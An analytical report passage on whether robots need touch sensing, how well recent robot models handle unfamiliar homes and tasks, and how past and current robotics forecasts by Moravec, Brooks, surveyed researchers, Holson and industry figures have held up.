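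Han and colleagues found that how a robot's control policy receives touch data matters as much as whether it receives any. Over 26 tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded 48% of the time without touch, 55% with raw touch readings, and 70% when LingBot-Touch processed the readings first. Another policy's success at moving eggs fell from 65% to 29% with raw readings, but was 66% with processed ones. This supports Brooks's argument that learning depends on processing sensor data well before learning from it, although much of the processing here was itself learned.

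Robots don't seem to need touch sensors with human-like detail for many jobs. Zorin and colleagues had robots turn a container while keeping it on the table. The robots succeeded 80% of the time with a $5 sensor that had a single measuring point and 70% of the time with a $965 gel sensor, though each sensor was tried only ten times. The fingertip's material also mattered. Even without touch readings, robots picked up and placed cans more reliably with soft, high-friction fingertips than with slippery ones.

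Researchers chose most of these tasks because touch ought to help with them. The results therefore show that touch can make a large difference, but not how much ordinary housework depends on it.

### Figure's fingertips

Brooks criticized Figure in 2025 for relying on household video. Figure's Helix 02 system, however, also uses touch sensors in each fingertip and a camera in each palm, which can see objects that the fingers hide from the head camera. Figure reports that the fingertips detect forces as small as the weight of three grams. That is roughly a tenth of the smallest force in the gel sensor's listed range.

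The company credits these additions with four new skills: unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill out of an organizer, pushing exactly 5 milliliters from a syringe, and picking metal parts out of a cluttered box. It shows a robot doing each one but gives no success rates. It also doesn't compare the robot with a version without touch, so much of the improvement may come from the palm cameras. Toyota's results make that plausible, at least for the pill and the metal parts. Touch is more likely to have helped with the syringe, because the plunger can stick or give way suddenly.

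### Managing without touch

A few people have lived for decades without touch or any sense of where their limbs are. One man, known in research as IW, lost both from the neck down at 19 after a viral infection. At first he couldn't control his movements at all, but he learned to move again by watching his limbs and imagining where they should be. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that he has to think about every action, even sitting. A head cold can keep him in bed because he can't concentrate well enough to move.

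Others have recovered less. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, GL, who has a similar condition, gave up walking because it took so much effort. *The contributions of vision and haptics to reaching and grasping* describes GO, who could trace shapes, tap his fingers and press with a requested force while watching his hand. After about 30 seconds without seeing his hand, he could no longer do these things. His hands were of little use to him in daily life.

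To show that people can manage without touch, one of Brooks's readers cited another case, a woman who was born without it and has a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk and that, judging from videos, her dexterity is very different from other people's. He doubts that she could do manual work in factories or nursing, which humanoid companies promise their robots will do without any changes to the job. This is a good reply to the claim that no manual work requires touch, but it is less persuasive about a robot that only has to be useful at home.

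In the same reply, Brooks says the humanoid companies are betting that they can match human dexterity at human speed. When another reader suggested that slow robots could work around the clock, he answered that he wasn't arguing about speed, and that current approaches wouldn't learn the tasks at all. But the woman with numb fingertips did light the match, so her difficulty is better evidence that a robot without touch would be slow and clumsy than that it would fail. A robot might still be worth having if it took four times as long to empty a dishwasher but did it overnight.

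Robots can already do some delicate work with cameras alone. In the tests by Han and colleagues, one policy separated stacked cups 95% of the time without touch. Robots can also use touch during training and then work without it, as the robot hands of Sadjadpour and colleagues did. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy trained this way in simulation. Using only cameras, it inserted a tube in 92% of attempts, but in only 58% when the researchers changed the camera conditions. A robot that infers contact from images depends heavily on those images looking familiar, which is a serious weakness in a home it hasn't seen before.

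*Synthetic and Bio-Artificial Tactile Sensing* notes that skin also has separate receptors for temperature and pain. IW could still feel both, so he had some protection from burns and cuts that a robot with only pressure sensors would lack. Engineers can provide much of this protection with thermometers and force limits. Smell and taste matter for fewer chores, mainly cooking, but a robot without them would have no direct way to learn what "sour" refers to.

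### Touch for skill and touch for concepts

The trials suggest that robots do practical tasks better with some sense of touch, especially finding hidden objects, inserting parts and keeping steady pressure on a surface. They don't show that a robot needs anything like the 17,000 touch receptors in a human hand. At present, better use of cheap sensors and more durable fingertips would probably help more than finer resolution. Matching human skill at every manual job may still require much richer sensing, since even the best touch-equipped robots often fail with locks and light bulbs.

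Touch matters for grounding a robot's concepts when two objects look the same. Zorin and colleagues trained robots to pick up identical-looking cans that were either empty or full of marbles. Policies without touch tended to use an average grip for both, while policies with touch learned a different grip for each. The policy π0.5 also sorted objects by stiffness much better with LingBot-Touch, rising from 41% to 81% on one robot hand and from 33% to 83% on another, though not every policy improved.

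Robots may need finer touch sensors to recognize texture than to assemble parts. *LuxTac* (2026) tested a sensor array with measuring points more than 4 millimeters apart. The array raised a robot's success at inserting a peg from 6 to 13 out of 15, but its success at sorting smooth cubes from dotted ones rose only from 5 to 6. A robot with such sensors could become good at assembly while learning almost nothing about roughness.

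These robots respond to weight and stiffness, which is part of what Harnad's test requires, but nobody has shown that they connect those properties to words or use them in unfamiliar situations. Language models can rate how much people use touch, though they have no sense of touch themselves. *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control* describes KS, a woman born with no bodily sensation, whose movements researchers have studied. They could also ask her to sort familiar objects by weight and texture from memory, as others asked blind people to sort animals by appearance. Her answers would help show how much a person can learn about what "heavy" and "rough" mean from sight and language alone.

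## How well robots now handle unfamiliar homes and tasks

A robot that folds towels well in its developers' laboratory can fail in a house where the table is lower and the towels are thicker. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence called this kind of generalization the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of acrobatics or dexterity. Its π0.5 model could do chores in homes absent from its training data, which included about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots in other homes, as well as data from other kinds of robot and from the web. Developers have since tested robots in more unfamiliar homes, on tasks they weren't trained for, and with arms that had never done the task. Success rates depend heavily on whether the home, the task or the arm is new, and on how much help the robot gets.

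### Thirty homes

In September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoids do three chores there, 140 times each. The robots ran Helix 2.5, a model pretrained on Index, the company's collection of videos of people at work. 박 (2026) describes the rules and results in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in whatever shape they fell, or messed up the bed.

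| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make a bed | Two pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet flat | 1 minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |

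A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole chore and nobody had to step in for safety. Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same design and the same training on the chores, but no pretraining, succeeded in 35, or 8%, though Figure reports 9%.

Figure calls these results zero-shot, but only the homes and objects were new. Engineers trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using recordings from other places, and then used that version unchanged in all 30 homes. They also checked, first with an AI model and then by eye, that none of the test toys, towels or bedding appeared in the training data. The trial shows that a robot can do a chore in a new home after learning it elsewhere, but not that it could do a different chore there.

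According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the evaluation was blind, and none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data. Even that small share could include video of a great many people folding towels, since 1.90% of the video Figure was receiving in a single day in August would be about 820 hours.

The 56% is also uncertain because of chance. For a success rate p over n independent trials, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.564 × 0.436/420) ≈ 0.024. That gives a 95% range of about 52% to 61%. But the trials weren't independent, since about 14 took place in each home, and a cramped bedroom makes every attempt at the bed harder. If results within a home had a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the range would widen to about 49% to 64%. Both ranges apply only to homes like these. The technology site 极客公园 remarked in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版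 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, responded that useful work takes reliability as well as generalization. Sunday reports that its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. As 极客公园 points out, the two results aren't directly comparable, because Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four towels. If each fold succeeds or fails independently, Figure's 62% for four towels implies about 89% for each towel (0.888⁴ ≈ 0.62), while Sunday's rate implies about 96% for four garments in a row. Sunday's robot still comes out well ahead, but a fair comparison would require both robots to fold the same laundry in the same homes. The same calculation gives Figure's robot about 94% per toy, so it can handle most single objects but often fails somewhere in a long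 chore.

The rise from 8% to 56% in Figure's numbers is hard to explain unless something in the videos of people carried over to the new homes. Another robot developer, Nikolai Ensslen, argued from the same numbers that imitation learning can't generalize, because a system that generalizes would work in a new place every time. This seems to confuse generalization with reliability. A robot that failed just as often in its own laboratory would be unreliable without having any particular trouble with new places.

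Figure's previous model, Helix 02, trained on data from the place where it was tested, yet 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much data on the task. This is some evidence that training in the same place gave Helix 02 no advantage, in which case much of the failure probably comes from the chores themselves. But the two models differ in other ways, so running Helix 2.5 in the homes where its chore data was recorded would be a better test.

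The model that scored 8% was also a weak comparison, because it started from random numbers and learned only from recordings of the chores. Helix 02 had started from a model already trained on pictures and text. Testing a model of that kind in the 30 homes would have shown whether robots learn more from videos of people than from web data. The result does show that pretraining on videos of people works much better than no pretraining, and that a robot can reach 56% on these chores without any web data.

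Figure also did not report how a person would do under the same rules. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes footage in which the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but spent more than five minutes on four towels. When it failed to grasp the last toy, it tried again from another angle. Figure says it hasn't solved the general problem, according to 腾讯科技.

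### Learning from one demonstration

While Figure's robots did familiar chores in new homes, Generalist AI has concentrated on new tasks. Its GEN-1.5 model holds 30 seconds of recent experience in memory, and an operator can fill part of that memory with a 3-to-12-second recording of someone doing the task. Live observations fill the rest, and the model predicts the robot's next movements without further training. Across ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. Training the model with ten small updates on five minutes of recordings per task raised the average to 83%.

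NVIDIA's GR00T 2 did somewhat better with one demonstration, but each company picked its own tasks, so this doesn't show which model is better. The two results do make it likely that learning from a single demonstration is a real ability of large robot models and isn't limited to one laboratory's model. *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* (Paxton, 2026) explains why this would be useful. An instruction to put away the groceries leaves out where the milk goes and which way the labels should face, while a demonstration shows both.

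Generalist recorded a demonstration in a simulator and used it to prompt a real robot, which then did the task with objects of different sizes in different positions. The model's pretraining had included no simulated data. Operators can also put two recordings in memory at once. Given one of unzipping a pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence, generating the movements in between without a demonstration of them.

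How much the model learns from a demonstration is less clear. Ten updates changed its weights by less than 0.15%, and Generalist AI compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. If so, the 59% and 83% partly reflect how similar the ten tasks were to what people did in the pretraining recordings. A task unlike anything in those recordings might need much more than five minutes.

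The company's earlier model, GEN-1, exceeded 99% on a few tasks after training on about an hour of robot data for each. That figure measures how reliable a robot can become at a task it has practiced, while the 59% measures how well it handles one it has just seen. A warehouse robot that packs the same box all year needs only the first ability, but a home robot would need both, because its owners wouldn't want to spend an hour training it for every new appliance or have it fail two times in five.

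### New instructions and different arms

Physical Intelligence's 2026 model, π0.7, follows instructions in words. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained it on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good ones, with each attempt labelled for speed, quality and any mistakes. When operators run the robot, they ask for the highest quality and no mistakes. They can also give it pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a separate image model generates from the instruction and the current view.

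The team tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, using 14 sequences of three to six instructions. It followed considerably more of the instructions than π0.5. A harder test reversed a task from the training data, in which robots had only moved food from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 could return the food to the fridge, but only with the generated pictures. The idea of the reversed task seems to have come from the image model, which had learned from the web, and the movements from the robot data.

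In another experiment, the robot had to fold shirts with two large industrial arms, though Physical Intelligence had recorded folding only on smaller, lighter ones. Using the generated pictures, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded a shirt with the large arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. People steering the small arms had often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 instead lowered the large gripper straight down, which suited the bigger arms better. This is the best evidence so far that differences between robots' bodies can be overcome. However, the operators were working through an awkward machine and would have folded the shirts far better by hand, so the similar success rates don't mean the robot folds as well as people do.

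The sweet potato and air fryer result has attracted the most attention, but it depended on coaching. A person gave the robot one instruction at a time, such as to open the air fryer, because Ai and colleagues write that simply asking for a cooked sweet potato would not have worked. The team then trained a second model to give the same instructions, and the robot did about as well without the person. It had learned a new chore of up to five minutes without anyone recording new movements for it.

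The company later found only two relevant recordings in the training data, BusinessGhana reports. According to Live in the Future, one showed a different robot pushing an air fryer closed, and the other showed a robot putting a plastic bottle inside an air fryer. Neither involved food, but together they cover much of the task. Ai and colleagues say they can't be certain which tasks are new because the dataset is so large. They estimate that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on known tasks with a new robot.

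Variety in the training data seems to make the new tasks possible. When the team removed the fifth of the robot data with the most varied tasks, the model got much worse at short new tasks, such as wiping a pair of headphones. Removing a random fifth had much less effect.

### Models that never trained as robots

The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can do some of this without specialized robot training. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and brushes, and it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge after five tries. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) reports two more informative tests, in which Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

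The contrast is too large to be due to chance, and it resembles what Kareer and colleagues found when robots learned from people. Knowledge of what to do seems to transfer fairly easily, even from text and pictures, but skill at precise contact doesn't. Speed is also a problem. When Astra directly controlled a walking four-legged robot at 50 commands a second, it lasted about five seconds.

Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, compared Astra with conventional robot software on a two-armed robot that had to select the right object. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts, at about $5 each, and the conventional software in 30%. On an easier version of the task, Astra succeeded only 25% of the time when it had to choose from a list of ready-made movements described in text. Its advantage apparently comes from looking at the scene and deciding where to move, which a fixed list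 prevents.

Figure, Generalist and Physical Intelligence all graded their own robots. An outside benchmark appeared in November 2026, but it tests language models controlling a simulated humanoid. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), each model attempts ten household and industrial tasks. It practices each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote during practice. The testers then score it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

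This design improves on Figure's trial by showing how much a system learns from its own attempts, which is the kind of learning Sutton wants. It also gives every system the same tasks. But a puzzle piece that would jam in reality may slide easily into place in simulation. An equivalent test for home robots would have an outside group choose the homes and keep the chores secret until the robots arrive, so the robots can't practice them. π0.7 can make a peanut butter sandwich and turn a shirt inside out, which are much like the tasks Holson proposed, but it had practiced both.

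### What improvisation shows

Some of the most interesting results are behaviors nobody asked for. Generalist gave GEN-1.5 five minutes of recordings of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When the robot had a banana instead of a brush, it swept with the banana. With a dustpan, it lifted the block and tipped it into the bowl, which no one had done in the recordings. When someone covered the bowl with a sheet of paper in another test, the robot removed the paper, put the block in, and sometimes put the paper back.

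One explanation is that the model understands something about the objects. A dustpan is wide and flat enough to carry a block, but a brush isn't, so the robot may have chosen a different movement to get the same result. If it does pick movements for their effects, that would be real progress toward conceptual grounding, because knowing what a dustpan can do to a block is a large part of knowing what a dustpan is.

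The other explanation is that the robot recombines familiar movements according to what things look like. Its training recordings must include thousands of people scooping and tipping things, and seeing a flat object with a handle may trigger those movements. The banana is even easier to explain this way, since the robot could have repeated the sweeping movement with whatever was in its hand, and a banana is firm enough to work. Putting the paper back also fits this explanation better. That doesn't help with the task, but people who lift a cover off something usually replace it.

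Generalist AI searched nearly 1.9 million scenes and found nothing closely resembling the dustpan trick. But it compared written descriptions of the scenes, so it could easily have missed a similar action described in different words, such as a cook lifting dough with a scraper. The company also shows these improvisations on video without reporting how often they succeed.

Ai and colleagues accept that π0.7 may mostly be "remixing" what it has seen, and argue that this is the essence of generalizing to new tasks. They add that whether a behavior is truly new makes little practical difference. That seems right for practical competence, and people also improvise largely with movements they already know. Whether the robot understands what it is doing depends on how it selects the movements. If it goes by appearance, it should fail when an object looks right but can't do the job.

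Experimenters could test whether a robot chooses tools by appearance or by predicting what will happen when it uses them. They could ask it to move a block into a bowl with either a dustpan that has a hole in it or something unfamiliar that would work, such as a stiff plastic folder. The hole would be larger than the block in half the trials and smaller in the other half. A robot that goes by appearance might always take the dustpan, or might avoid any dustpan with a hole. A robot that predicts what will happen to the block should use the folder only when the block would fall through the hole.

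Testers would need to score the robot's first choice, before it could learn by trial and error, and count every attempt. They would also need to use many such pairs of tools and search the training videos for similar movements as well as similar words. They should keep the pairs secret, as with the chores.

A further test would use two dustpans that look identical, one made of rubber so soft that it sags under the block. Any robot that learns from its mistakes should switch dustpans after a failed attempt. The experimenters could then ask it to carry a full cup across the room on one of the dustpans. If it had learned only that the soft one was bad for moving blocks, it would have no reason to choose the stiff one for the cup.

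## What has been forecast and how earlier forecasts fared

A robot that finishes a chore in an unfamiliar home a little over half the time is behind some forecasts and ahead of others. Many forecasts by roboticists and AI researchers can now be judged, because the dates they gave have passed or are close.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Expected date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots at the level of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person | 2010, 2020, 2030, 2040 | The household chores of the first stage came late |
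| AI researchers, 2016 | Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | About 2022 | Late: reliable, but slow |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | No known demonstration |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets on two legs | About 2028 | In effect met in 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Carry a package from a vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | No plausible demonstration by mid-2026 |
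| Brooks, 2018 | Help elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one by mid-2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Five major cities in 2025 |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Missed |
| Holson, 2025 | The hardest of fifteen household challenges | 12 to 18 months, longer for one | Most done in about three |

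Hans Moravec's forecasts are the oldest. In *Mind Children* he wrote that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years, or by 2038. His 1999 book *Robot* forecast four generations of robots, each compared to an animal and dated by when computers would match the processing power of that animal's brain. He expected the lizard-level robots of 2010 to do simple chores such as dusting and taking out the garbage. Computers became fast enough in time, but general-purpose household robots didn't follow. People instead bought robots that only clean floors. Rodney Brooks says in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes.

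### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About thirty people answered each question on robots. Their median forecasts were 5.6 years until robots could fold laundry, 8.4 years until they could assemble LEGO sets and 11.8 years until they could beat the fastest human runners in a 5 km race.

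Earlier forecasts were too optimistic about laundry. Sunday Robotics' machine folds 99.1% of garments successfully, but Figure's takes more than a minute per towel, which is too slow for work in a clothing store. The forecasts were too pessimistic about running. In April 2026 a robot made by the phone company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, beating the human record of 57:20 (Ars Technica's *Robot runner handily beats humans in half-marathon, setting new record*, 2026). At that average pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has. The robot steered itself, though Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) mentions a premapped course and a crew of handlers. In August two robots beat Usain Bolt's time for 100 meters, then crashed into a padded wall (Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’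 is as ridiculous as it is impressive*).

The respondents also got the order wrong. They thought machines would need 33.8 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, six times as long as they predicted for laundry. ScienceBlog reports that leading models now match or exceed people at competition mathematics, while robots succeed at roughly 12% of real household tasks. Figure's 56% success rate is much higher, but the company had trained its robots for each of the three chores. The AI researchers surveyed underestimated the difficulty of laundry even though Moravec's paradox was nearly thirty years old at the time.

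Respondents to later surveys expected robots to manage laundry later than the 2016 respondents had, though the expected date did not move steadily back. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 16 respondents in 2019 gave a median 55% chance of this within ten years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. These researchers also gave laundry at least an even chance within ten years, and they expected it sooner than respondents to a similar 2022 survey had. They still gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of 18 tasks that both surveys covered. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible if a top laboratory could manage it within a year of deciding to, so one could argue that laundry already qualifies.

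The forecasts for all human work are even less stable. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people by the late 2130s in the 2016 survey, by 2164 in the 2022 survey and by 2116 in the 2023 survey. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about every task instead of every job, the answer was 2047, which is 69 years earlier, though the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Wording also affected the answers to the question about tasks. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability gave even odds within 17 years, while those asked to give a probability for a given year gave even odds within 34. These forecasts show that AI researchers disagree and are unsure, but the forecasts are a poor guide to any particular date.

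### Brooks grades himself

Brooks published his dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has graded them every year since. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up well and that he had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic.

His record is good, partly because of the form of his predictions. In most of them, he says that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the technology arrives before then, so it holds even if the technology never arrives. Among his robot predictions, only the one about dexterous hands also has a deadline, 2040, and could fail because of a delay. He has done worse with deadlines outside robotics. He expected space tourists to be making short flights more than once a week by 2026, but both companies that sell such flights have paused them.

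Brooks also decides for himself what counts as a correct prediction. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Many passengers of Waymo, Google's robotaxi company, would probably say that they already use one. Brooks doesn't think Waymo has delivered what companies promised, because remote staff advise the cars and gig workers shut doors that passengers leave open. The distinction is reasonable, but a less friendly grader would mark the prediction wrong. He was stricter with himself on his prediction about the 50 cities, for which he agreed to count Waymo-style services, and he still expects to be right.

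His verdicts on robots are harder to dispute. In 2019 a carmaker and a humanoid company released a film of a robot getting out of a van and taking a package to a front step. Seven years later, he says, the industry is not much closer to doing even that in practice. He also wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown a robot that could get around almost any American home, because the homes in humanoid videos were "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways. Figure's trial in 30 rented homes a few weeks later weakens this complaint somewhat, although its three chores don't test stairs or narrow passages.

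### The humanoid Olympics

Forecasters have also been wrong in the other direction. In September 2025, Holson set fifteen household challenges in five events in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* and demonstrated them himself. To win a medal, a team had to send an uncut, normal-speed video of a general-purpose robot doing the task on its own, in no more than ten times Holson's time.

He meant the list partly as a prediction. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had expected robots to complete some bronze tasks within a month or two, silver and gold ones over the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. He estimated that the dress shirt task was 3 to 10 years away, because buttons are difficult and a strong hand that fits inside a sleeve is hard to build.

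| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence |
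| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: Xingdong Era |
| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

IHMC's robot went through its door in 18 seconds in October 2025. Physical Intelligence published most of the other results on December 22 in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company had fine-tuned a model based on π0.6, using under nine hours of new recordings for most tasks. The same training produced no successes when applied to an ordinary vision-language model that had not been trained on robot data.

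Holson says in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* that robots completed nearly all the challenges within three months, about fifteen months sooner than he had expected. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era reported peeling the orange without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). That brought the total to thirteen of fifteen challenges within about seven months. Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with eleven, not the ten in the table, probably because it counts an orange that the company's robot peeled with a tool. The company doesn't count that one. Its robot picked the key up from a table, but the version where someone drops the key into the robot's only free hand is still open. No one has claimed the push door either, which is little evidence that it is hard, since Holson thought the pull door was harder.

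Holson had picked tasks that he thought would need force sensing, hands with several fingers, or a robot that could get wet. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him as writing, "I was wrong on all those counts." Physical Intelligence had used cameras and two-fingered grippers. Holson now thinks that a camera close to the fingers lets a robot judge force from how things squash, as when a knife presses into bread. Brooks had cited the same list as a sign of how far robots were from dexterity, so the result counts against his view too, at least for jobs where force has visible effects.

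But a medal requires only one good video. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. At that rate, a robot has about a 97% chance of producing at least one good video in five takes, but its owner would see it fail nearly half the time.

Holson has since set fifteen harder tasks, including catching a thrown egg, hammering in a nail and putting on a duvet cover, for which he allows 46 minutes. Figure's robots have made beds since then, but with only a duvet and two pillows, while Holson's bronze task also requires sheets. He writes that he is less confident in his guesses than he used to be.

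### From a demonstration to a product

Forecasts about self-driving cars are the closest to being settled. Google's cars were driving on public roads in 2009. People in part of Phoenix could hail one without a driver in 2020, and Holson says he couldn't buy a ride until 2024. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Brooks says that in mid-2026 all of Tesla's supposedly driverless taxis still had a person in the front or in a car following behind.

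The driverless cars that eventually arrived also fell short of what companies had promised. People had imagined a family car that needed no driver, but they got a taxi fleet with human support. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars handled more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests piled up, stationary cars blocked intersections, and the company suspended service. In May 2026 it took its cars off freeways after several safety incidents. Waymo's early rival Cruise had already shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit.

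If home robots needed the same 11 to 15 years after Physical Intelligence's videos, they would go on sale between 2036 and 2040. They could come sooner because a broken plate is much less serious than a crash, so a company can sell a robot that makes more mistakes. They could also come later because a home robot has to do dozens of different jobs in kitchens that all differ, while a self-driving car only has to drive, mostly on marked roads.

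The humanoid Olympics changed Holson's own estimate in a way that fits this history. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six, because he had expected even a useful demonstration to take much longer. He didn't reduce the time he expects engineers to need after a demonstration to make the robot work with a different sock, on a different table, in different light. He says each of these steps seems to take about ten times as much data.

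Forecast dates for products have mostly been too early, while some recent demonstrations came sooner than forecast. But nobody has convincingly demonstrated a robot that lifts an elderly person out of bed or delivers a package indoors, although engineers have wanted both for years. The demonstrations that beat their forecasts were of short, self-contained jobs that a team could attempt repeatedly with no person in the way.

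### Forecasts still open

The people now making forecasts nearly all have something to sell.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | What the forecaster sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | Humanoids match human-level ability | 2026 | Chips and software for robots |
| Elon Musk of Tesla | Optimus on public sale, for as little as $20,000 | End of 2027 | Optimus |
| A humanoid company's chief executive | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 | Humanoids |
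| The chief executive of Boston Dynamics | Humanoids enter homes | 2031 to 2036 | Humanoids, for factories first |
| Benjie Holson | Home robots | 2032 at the earliest | Warehouse robots, through his employer |
| Jonathan Hurst of Agility | Useful work in homes | About 2036 | Warehouse humanoids |
| Rodney Brooks | Robot hands in use still far worse than human ones | Beyond 2036 | Warehouse robots |
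| Morgan Stanley | Nearly a billion humanoids | 2050 | Banking and investment advice |

Newsroom America reports the forecasts by Huang, Musk, Hurst and Morgan Stanley. Huang's forecast of "human-level ability", made in January 2026, has less than four weeks left. The phrase is too vague to grade precisely, since robots already run faster than people. But it usually means a machine that can do a person's manual work, and in that sense the forecast has failed. Joydeep Biswas, who works on humanoids at the University of Texas, told AIhub (2026) in November that functioning humanoids of this kind are "absolutely not" available today. He also describes a sudden jump in what humanoids can do at RoboCup, a robot soccer competition where the organizers play the robots every year and now find it slightly less easy to win.

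Musk could be right about sales even if Optimus can do very little. 1X's Neo home robot, for example, costs $20,000 but still needs a remote operator for most tasks. Musk said in January that only some Optimus robots were doing simple work in Tesla's factories. According to Brooks, Musk has also said that Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue, while Morgan Stanley forecasts a total humanoid market of more than $5 trillion in 2050.

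Forecasts of robot numbers are easier to check against history. Companies shipped roughly 15,000 humanoids in 2025. Putting one in 10% of US households by the end of 2030 would take about 13 million, so shipments would have to multiply by about 3.6 every year even if every humanoid went to an American home. Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion requires shipments to grow about 49% a year for 25 years, ignoring robots that wear out. Brooks describes the growth in launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, 38% a year for eight years, as very high for a complex technology. The household forecast is not believable. Morgan Stanley's would be remarkable but is possible, because consumer products can spread faster than rockets and growth from a small base is easy at first.

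Commercial interest explains part of the disagreement. People who need investors for humanoids give early dates, and three of the four people with the most cautious forecasts work for companies that put robots in warehouses. Holson's estimate deserves some extra weight because he moved it away from his colleague Brooks's view after losing his own bet.

### Forecasts about understanding

Almost all of these predictions concern practical competence. A robot could fold laundry at shop speed, sell a million units and win all of Holson's medals without anyone learning whether it has a concept of "fragile". In the 2016 survey, the task closest to physical understanding was to experiment with a ball in a simulated world and write down the equations that govern it, which a system could do without knowing which cups break. The median forecast for this task was 14.8 years, or about 2031.

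Brooks has made two predictions that are closer to this report's question. He doesn't expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He thinks no robot will have any real idea of its own existence, or of people as a six-year-old understands them, before 2050. Both are again "no earlier than" predictions, and he gives no test for either.

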